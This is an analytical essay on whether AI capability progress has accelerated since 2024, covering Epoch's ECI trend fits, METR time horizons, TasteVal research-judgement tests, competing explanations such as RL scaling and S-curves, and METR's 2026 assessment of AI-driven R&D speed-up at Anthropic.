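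April 2024 is a surprising date for the bend because it is five months before the first reasoning models. Part of the explanation may be the fitting method. If the two lines have to meet, a sudden jump in scores makes the bend appear earlier, because the steeper line has to start rising before the jump to reach the level after it. When two connected lines are fitted to the scores of ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the best-fitting bend falls in early 2024, even though the largest jump came between June and December of that year.

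But progress may really have sped up before September. The best non-reasoning models in Epoch's table gained about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), then about 11 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Both figures rest on only a few models with wide intervals. Still, they are a reason to treat a speedup in reasoning models and a speedup in AI overall as separate claims.

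### Eight curves and four measures

A search for a single bend in the trend assumes that progress was steady on both sides of it. Epoch AI's April 2026 study dropped that assumption. The eight curves it tested on later data ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a coding index. It built the mathematics index from results on problems ranging from competition questions to the research-level FrontierMath, and the coding index from a test called WeirdML V2. The mathematics index uses results on individual questions, which removes one weakness of the ECI.

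On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line starts higher and rises roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch reached the same conclusion when it changed which models it counted, and when it filled in the days between releases so that more frequent launches wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress.

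For any one measure, several of the other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines. Two lines describe a single change in rate followed by steady progress, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve on these scales means that progress keeps getting faster, with no particular date at which a new phase began. With the data available in April 2026, it was much easier to rule out a single steady trend on these three measures than to choose between the alternatives.

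WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line best predicted progress on it. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests, plausibly, that developers have not aimed their recent RL at this kind of work. Progress on WeirdML may also have sped up without the analysis detecting it, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The result does suggest that the acceleration may be uneven even within programming. It provides little evidence about work that is hard to grade, because a program grades WeirdML too.

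### Signs of a later break

The models that AISI had tested by May 2026 performed above the trend since 2024 on its own set of hacking tasks. This is a hint of a second acceleration, again in a field where success is easy to check.

The most detailed evidence of a later break comes from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then chooses the next experiment, and the process repeats until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem.

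GPT-4 had a compute multiplier of 0.03, meaning that experts matched its results with about 3% of the computing time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experts' computing time. In December 2025, the multiplier's doubling time fell from 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) to 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), and the two intervals don't overlap.

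Faster general progress doesn't explain this. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against the ECI, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Either the models became much better specifically at choosing experiments, or the same progress raises the multiplier more as models approach the experts' level.

The second possibility deserves some weight, because the quality of the final results shows no significant break. People usually make quick progress on a new problem and then slow down. Suppose an expert's score doubles between hour 5 and hour 10 but rises by only a tenth between hour 20 and hour 40. A model that improves from the expert's 5-hour score to the 10-hour score doubles its compute multiplier, and its result is twice as good. Improving from the 20-hour score to the 40-hour score also doubles the multiplier, but the result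 is only a tenth better. If experts' progress looks like this, steady improvement in final results would make the multiplier rise sharply as models caught up with the experts. The savings in chip time would still be real, and valuable to a developer short of chips, but they wouldn't show that the models had begun to improve faster.

In a side experiment that fits this reading, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions. Models have closed half of the gap between a naive guess and the smallest error that random noise allows, and one smooth curve describes the whole period since GPT-4 Turbo reasonably well. Both this result and the steady trend in final results are too noisy to rule out a break. For now, though, TasteVal is stronger evidence for a change in the rate at which models save experimental compute than for a change in the rate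 at which their research improves.

### The index in late 2026

After growth in the ECI sped up in 2024, it held steady at the new rate. Epoch AI's analysis of data up to 1 September 2026 found that the records set by reasoning models rose by 14 points a year. Reasoning models began with a jump, which put them about 5 points ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models in September 2024. Their faster improvement then widened the gap to 18 points by June 2026, when their trend line stood at 162 and the non-reasoning line, if continued, would have reached about 144. This comparison assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept improving at their old average pace, which nobody can check because developers stopped building frontier models of that kind. If the assumption holds, the ECI shows a lasting change in rate as well as a one-time jump.

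In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, very close to the trend line's value of 165.3 for its release date.

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the newest record, with an ECI score of 173.4 according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is second at 169.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2's release to 9 November. Epoch's trend analysis predates both models, so the record score is second-hand and comes from a later edition of the index, and small differences from the older scores mean little.

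Taken at face value, Fable 5.2's score of 173.4 is only just compatible with the line. Epoch's table gives about 167.9 for 9 November, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164.4 to 173.9, so Fable 5.2 is 5.5 points above the line, or about five months early. No earlier record-setter in the reasoning series was more than about 2 points away from the line. Adding Astra and Fable 5.2 to the other 13 models raises the fitted slope modestly, from 14.2 to 15.5 points a year.

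The ECI does show faster progress after TasteVal's break if the series is split there. Records set by reasoning models rose by 12.6 points a year up to November 2025. From GPT-5.2 Pro, in December, to Astra, they rose by 16.9 points a year, or 19.6 with Fable 5.2 included. The match is more interesting because nobody chose the date to fit the ECI. But the second group has only seven models, and much of the difference depends on one score that Epoch's analysis doesn't cover.

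By July 2027, Epoch's line would be at about 177 and the faster one at about 184, far enough apart to compare the two readings. Until then, the index supports little more than a rise of 14 to 15 points a year, with a possible speed-up since December 2025.

### What the tests leave out

Epoch cautions that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which makes them convenient for both testing models and training them with RL. Even a real acceleration there may be little evidence of faster progress on tasks such as negotiating a contract or managing a team.

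Fable 5.2's other results are similarly uneven. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 58.7% for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge rates finished work. On HealthBench, a medical test, Fable 5.2 scored 60%, against 62% for the best earlier Claude model. It did make a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, so the improvement isn't limited to puzzles.

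Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to measuring what happens when the scoring is unclear. For four of their problems, they made a version that told the model only that a hidden score existed, not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5, an older model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost between 50% and 60% of their efficiency. If that held generally, progress on tasks with unclear scoring would lag behind progress on tasks with clear scoring but move at a similar speed. Two models and four problems are too few to establish this, and neither drop was statistically significant.

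These tests differ from the real work of AI developers in other ways. TasteVal's problems run on one chip and usually take less than ten minutes to score, while frontier developers run huge experiments in parallel. TasteVal also supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure whether models can tell which problems are worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a newly invented component, though the human experts' solutions had none either.

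The ECI also does not measure price or speed, which matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that the index covers smaller models less completely, because Epoch tests frontier models first. Cheap models could therefore catch up quickly and greatly change how people use AI without raising the index's top score.

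Epoch would like to include benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics, but it is hard to find ones that cover enough models from both before and after 2024. Researchers can use a new test to track progress from now on, but old models may no longer be available for testing. Without their scores, nobody can tell whether progress used to be slower.

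## Competing explanations of the faster trend since 2024

Capability indices have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, and analysts disagree about why. Reinforcement learning (RL) may be a lasting new way to improve models with more compute, or it may have given them a temporary boost. It may also have helped mainly by letting models use more compute on each answer. Some analysts see RL as the latest in a series of techniques whose gains each level off, and others suspect that the benchmarks exaggerate the change. Several of these explanations could be partly true at once, but they imply different things about how long the faster pace can last and what to expect in 2026.

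### RL as something new to scale

OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models show accuracy in competition mathematics rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute. DeepSeek published a similar curve for R1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* takes these curves as a sign that RL scales much as pretraining does, at least in mathematics and coding. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier, and o3 was substantially better at mathematics, science and coding.

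If RL is a lasting source of progress, the faster pace should have continued through 2026. It did on the ECI, where the frontier kept rising by about 14 points a year and GPT-6 Astra's score in September was close to the trend line. This explanation has the best record so far, but its prediction was also the easiest to meet, because it only required the pace to stay the same. Several competing explanations also predicted no change until some later date.

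The timing of the faster trend fits RL for long reasoning less well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that when METR's data is fitted with a line with one bend, the faster trend starts in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. The fitting method may account for part of this gap, as it may for the ECI's early bend. Even so, several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend, and RL for long reasoning can't have improved models trained without it. It explains the jump in late 2024 and the pace since then better than it explains the gains in spring 2024.

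### A boost from a low base

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI was at a "crossover point". He said developers were spending so little on RL that raising that from $0.1 million to $1 million gave huge gains, and that they were racing to spend hundreds of millions. The philosopher Toby Ord was less optimistic, arguing in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL had been good value only because it started at such a small scale.

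Suppose RL uses *r* times as much compute as pretraining. Ten times as much RL then multiplies the total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

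RL compute can grow faster than the training budget only until RL takes up most of that budget. If RL starts at 1% of a budget that grows fourfold a year, and RL compute grows tenfold a year, RL's share is multiplied by 2.5 every year. It would reach the whole budget after ln(100)/ln(2.5), or about 5.0 years. OpenAI increased RL compute much faster than tenfold a year between o1 and o3. The next table shows how long RL would take to reach the whole budget at several growth rates, with the same starting share and budget growth.

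| Growth of RL compute | Time to half the budget | Time to the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Tenfold every five months | 11 months | 13 months |
| Tenfold every four months | 9 months | 10 months |
| Tenfold every three months | 6 months | 7 months |

The 1% starting point is only an assumption. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% as much compute as pretraining. The figure was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though both models also learned from reasoning that other models wrote. If RL compute started at 20%, it would reach the whole budget in less than two years even at tenfold annual growth.

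Epoch expected RL compute to catch up with that of the largest training runs by about 2026. xAI may have reached that point earlier. A chart shown at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL had used as much compute as its pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL compute, after which he thought growth would no longer be cheap.

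The slowdown should then have been severe. RL compute that grows tenfold every four months increases by three powers of ten in a year. Once it can grow only as fast as the budget, which grows fourfold a year, it increases by 0.6 powers of ten. If each power of ten adds the same amount of ability, RL's yearly contribution would fall by four-fifths.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, turned this argument into a forecast. The time horizon had been doubling every 3.5 months, and the post's best guess was that this pace would start to slow in 2026. It described a possible return to the old seven-month doubling by 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings multiply the horizon by about 116, compared with about 11 for seven-month doublings. Models would keep that gain after the slowdown, leaving them roughly two years ahead of the old trend.

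No such slowdown has appeared on the ECI. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, a score of 155.1. If the record had risen from there at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, it would have been about 159 in September 2026, but Astra scored 167.

METR's series is harder to interpret. Some commenters on the forum post thought that the 80% time horizon had returned to its earlier slope after o3. Lewis reports that the 80% horizon was about 40% longer for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon was nearly two and a half times as long. The two models came out ten weeks apart, so a 40% gain corresponds to a doubling time of about five months. That is longer than 3.5 months but shorter than seven, and the estimate rests on a single pair of models.

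If the gains of 2025 had come mostly from easy growth in RL compute, and that growth had ended when expected, progress in 2026 should have been much slower than it was. Either the leading developers could increase RL compute further than outsiders thought, or RL became more efficient, or other improvements became the main source of progress. A slowdown in 2027 remains possible.

### Performance bought with longer answers

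A model that writes out more reasoning costs more per use. If most of the recent gains came from longer reasoning, the trend is faster partly because people are willing to pay more per answer.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the gains came from longer output. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate that model's score at the older model's output length. He attributed the difference between this estimate and the older model's actual score to training, and the rest of the gain to longer output.

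| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company. The effects of RL training and longer outputs also can't be fully separated, because the reasoning model could use outputs up to 30 times as long only after RL had trained it to. Without that training, the extra length might have helped little. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to each. Ord's point about cost holds under either split, since someone has to pay for the longer output every time.

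He expects later gains to depend on it even more. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that slope the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about this figure: OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the charts have few points. It also cites a study at much smaller scales in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another.

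Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to treating every increase in cost as performance gained by spending more. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) distinguishes between a model that spends more on the same task and one that takes on bigger tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $10. If the next model does ten-hour tasks for $100, its cost per task is ten times higher but still a tenth of what the person would charge. Developers could repeat that kind of gain many times. If the next model instead needs $100 for a two-hour task, it costs half as much as the person, and one more step like that would make it more expensive than the person.

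The test is whether the cost of the tasks grows faster than their length. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was repeatable, with some exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. Ord thinks the dollar cost may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks, according to the summary of his articles in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

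Epoch AI replies that his cost comparison includes only models that led the field when they were released, and so misses how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch's rough overall estimate is a five- to tenfold fall each year, although part of that estimate depends on small, cheap models whose benchmark scores may overstate their ability.

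Falling costs make an expensive ability affordable later, but they don't show how developers first reached it, so Ord could be right about the frontier and Epoch about what happens a year later. The ECI's steady rise in 2026 doesn't show whether Ord or Greenblatt is right, because the index doesn't account for price.

Longer output more plausibly explains the jump in late 2024 than it explains the steady pace since. Developers can switch from short answers to long ones only once. To keep adding the same gain every year, they would have to keep multiplying the amount of output relative to the size of the task, and it would eventually cost more than human work. Epoch also notes that earlier models could not do some tasks, including many of METR's, however much inference compute they used.

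### Benchmarks in the areas that improve fastest

Researchers write new benchmarks that current models can partly solve, and developers train models on tasks that a program can grade. Both practices favour mathematics and coding. As tests of these skills make up a larger share of an index, the index can rise faster even if progress has not sped up in any area.

If models gain 20 points a year on mathematics and coding tests and 5 points a year on everything else, an index that weights the two kinds equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks then raise the share of mathematics and coding to three-quarters, the index rises by 16.25 points a year. The trend becomes 30% steeper even though the models are improving no faster in either area.

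Lewis suspects that roughly this effect caused the 2024 bends in both the ECI and METR's series, although the ECI is not a simple average. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions in software work, while the harder ones need many actions in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 95% per step raises that to 60%. The same small improvement therefore looks much bigger once the tests move from single steps to long tasks.

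WeirdML, the coding benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, supports this explanation to some extent. Lewis treats it as a rough control because it is a single test that hasn't changed. The 2026 results don't help decide whether the acceleration was real, because once most of the tests are about reasoning, the index can keep rising at the steeper rate without any further shift toward them.

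### One S-curve after another

Most techniques improve quickly at first and then level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the techniques behind AI progress have been following this pattern, and that the overall trend will soon visibly flatten without a new breakthrough.

They fitted METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). A single sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. That is the date after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month instead of more. They then fitted a second model,

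horizon = γ₁ × base(t) × [1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t)],

where *base* and *reasoning* are separate sigmoids, γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes, and the reasoning part is zero for models without it. The inflection point for base models fell on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out, and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

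The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The second model uses six parameters for its two curves, and only seven of the 15 AI models can inform the reasoning curve, whose inflection point falls half a year after the last of them. Ge and colleagues had too few AI models to hold any back for testing, so they judged each curve on the data they had used to fit it. The mean squared error was 27 for the single sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest AI models count most because their horizons are longest. Overestimating GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon by a factor of two adds about 12 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 214-minute horizon by a tenth adds about 460.

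One of Ge and colleagues' own results shows how unreliable the comparison is. They also tried exponential curves for both components, with an error of 2,875. This version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case (with γ₂ close to zero), so it could hardly have fit worse than METR's if both had been fitted by the same criterion. Its error was eight times larger because they had fitted it by yet another criterion. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they offer the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

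Later models soon rose above the single sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, and its horizon was close to the curve, which puts the ceiling below about twice GPT-5's horizon, or seven hours on METR's newer scale. Opus 4.6, released in the week before the paper's date, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. Horizons this long are uncertain, but both models' true horizons would have to be far below METR's estimates to fit under that ceiling.

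The two-part forecast has not been properly tested. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level gives a horizon of about 10 hours in July 2026, when the forecast departs from METR's trend line. The reasoning factor can at most double after that, so the plateau would be around 20 hours, which is longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. The ECI, which offers an indirect check, rose by about 11 points between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. If 5 points still correspond roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon grew fourfold, which doesn't look like a plateau. However, the two scores come from different editions of the index, and the conversion is old.

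Even continued growth would not refute the general idea, because Ge and colleagues expect a new breakthrough to restart growth. Testing the idea would require identifying that breakthrough independently of the growth it is supposed to explain.

A chain of S-curves can look like one exponential curve because techniques multiply each other's effects. In the table below, three techniques each multiply ability by up to ten. Each technique's effect follows an S-curve on a logarithmic scale, with midpoints in years 1, 3 and 5.

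| Year | Technique A | Technique B | Technique C | Total ability | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | – |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5× |
| 2 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 10 | 3.0× |
| 3 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 99 | 3.1× |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 303 | 3.0× |
| 6 | 10 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 756 | 2.5× |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 959 | 1.3× |
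| 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 994 | 1.0× |

From year 1 to year 5, ability grows about threefold every year, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart would fit it almost perfectly. Technique A's contribution to that growth has nearly ended by year 3, and technique B's by year 5. An analyst could correctly call this a continuation, based on total growth, or a new phase every two years, if a phase means a change in what causes the growth.

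The steady rate depends on how the techniques are spaced. If technique B arrives a year earlier, ability grows almost sixfold between years 1 and 2, because A and B overlap. It then grows only about 1.7-fold between years 3 and 4, while C is still getting started. The acceleration of 2024 could come from a similar overlap, with RL arriving before older methods had stopped producing gains. The faster growth would last only if new techniques kept arriving at the faster pace.

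Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed set of sigmoids that all start growing at once. The growth rate falls as each one flattens, so the total slows in stages until it stops growing. Steady exponential growth needs a supply of new techniques, and it is hard to tell from the total when that supply has ended. In the table, the total still triples in year 5, although no fourth technique is coming, and growth has almost stopped by year 7.

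## Evidence from inside AI companies and from published discoveries

A chain of S-curves keeps its pace only while new techniques keep arriving, and until recently people had to find nearly all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their models now help with the search by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If that help is large, AI progress has a new cause, because it comes partly from earlier AI progress. It may also speed up, since each model would help its developer finish the next one sooner. Researchers call the extreme case, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, recursive self-improvement.

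Released models are a poor guide to whether this is happening, because a company can use a new model internally for months before selling it. Companies also rarely publish how much their researchers get done. The most detailed evidence comes from a single investigation inside one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

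Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, figures on how much its AI agents cost to run, and about 15 interviews, according to METR's text as cited in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR worked from records of these models and did not ask to try them.

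METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period falls after the 2024 bend, so this would be a second speed-up. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four figures from the assessment are in circulation, and they measure different things.

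| Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models on the AECI since October 2025, against the earlier rate |
| 1.1× to 2.9× | The same comparison under other choices of data and method |
| 1.4× | The comparison with all developers' models included |
| About 2× (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise within a single analysis. The range of 1.3 to 3 is a better summary of the uncertainty because METR said that, given everything it saw, values in that range would not surprise it.

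### Why the figure drops to 1.4

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, competitors' scores may be a worse guide to real progress, and 1.9 may be the better figure.

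A fairly small error in the baseline could explain much of the apparent speed-up. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was a third faster than the scores show, the speed-up ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up, and readers can't rule this out.

The lower figure, 1.4, also agrees with the public index, the ECI. Records set there by reasoning models rose about 1.3 times as fast from December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra as they had before, or about 1.6 times as fast with Claude Fable 5.2 included. The two indices share a method and many benchmarks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, 1.4 is better supported than 2 as an estimate for the industry.

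### A jump or a lasting speed-up

Anthropic had already published some of its own measurements in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Claude Opus 4.7 was on the old trend, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about 5.8 points above it. That pattern looks more like one exceptional model than a new slope, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models can make that case.

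A single jump can easily look like a change of slope. Suppose a developer's models are spread evenly over a year, and every model in the second half scores *J* points above the old trend. A straight line fitted to the year is then 1.5*J* points a year steeper than the old trend, even though nothing except the jump has changed. With *J* = 5.8 and an old slope of 14 points a year, as on the ECI, the fitted slope is 14 + 8.7 = 22.7, or 1.6 times the old one. The effect is large, though this is only a guide to its size because the slope of Anthropic's index may differ from 14.

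The unreleased models are evidence against the simplest explanation, that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic has not released. If the old pace had returned, adding later models should have lowered the estimate slightly, but it rose. A second jump would also explain the rise, and a few models are limited evidence.

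In the next table, one unit is a year of progress at the old pace. All three accounts give 1.9 units for the year to October 2026. In the last account, the pace starts at the old level and grows by a constant proportion.

| Account of the past year | Pace in October 2026 | Progress over the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| One jump worth 0.9 units, old pace otherwise | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A new, steady pace | 1.9 | 1.9 |
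| A pace that keeps growing | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The first would be a level shift, the second a change in rate, and the third a self-reinforcing loop. It's hard to choose between them with confidence from the published scores alone. METR judges that the pace is about twice what it was, which matches the second. That estimate could be too low, since METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text.

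Another year of new models should distinguish the three accounts fairly well, provided that the benchmarks can still measure improvement. Bot Mutiny notes that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated.

### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute presumably kept improving the models as it grew, but its growth did not speed up, so it can't explain why progress did. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

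Even if compute is ruled out, the speed-up could still have come from more researchers, better data or a run of good ideas rather than from AI. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. For AI to account for most of it a year later, AI's contribution must have grown quickly or the other causes must have faded. Both are possible. The evidence Anthropic withheld includes estimates of algorithmic progress that would help settle the question.

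If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up, its own contribution is less than twofold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes the remaining factor of 1.15. By the same calculation, AI's factor is 2.4 when the total speed-up is 3 and 1.2 when it is 1.3.

This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above two plausible. The September system card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR's central figures, taken literally,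 don't imply one either.

METR still thought that Anthropic had been too reassuring. It calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and readers would surely have learned more from "about two" than from "not yet two". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

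### Staff estimates, merged code and automated work

Anthropic's employees report far bigger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount.

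The gap between 12 and 2 is less strange than it looks. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

1 / (1 − p + p/12).

With *p* = 0.55, the overall speedup is 2.0, and even with *p* = 0.8 it is only 3.75. Employees who answer for the tasks where they use AI most could therefore honestly report a 12-fold speedup while the company as a whole doubles its pace. But the same arithmetic would fit many other pairs of numbers, so the polls add little evidence.

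METR (2026) had already raised the problem in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's survey for its small sample, coarse answers and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar complaint about a later survey, and asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

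The amount of code produced can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. In one model based on such assumptions, research output depends on code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the share of research effort that goes into coding. Eight times the code then multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 if *s* is a third and 2.8 if *s* is a half.

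The argument's weak point is its assumption that each line of code is worth as much as before. AI models can write longer code than a person would for the same job, and people write code for less important purposes when it takes little effort. If only half of the extra code is as valuable as before, the multiplier on code is 4.5 instead of 8, and a researcher with *s* = 1/3 gains a factor of 1.65. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

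Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index is the clearest public sign of a change in how the company works, but it measures who does the work and is weak evidence of speed. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old pace, the work as a whole would have gone 1.35 times as fast.

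The interviews fit that calculation. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although they described "signs of life". So far, what has changed in the causes of progress is that people find improvements faster with AI's help.

Evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interpreted its models' results as flat on real research tasks from inside the company. If he is right, the steady gains on public benchmarks have not carried over to the work that the loop depends on. AI could still be speeding up research at OpenAI, since a model that fails to finish a task alone may save a researcher hours on it. But flat results weaken the case for extending METR's conclusion from one company to the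 whole industry.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and wrote that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR remained free to publish the conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

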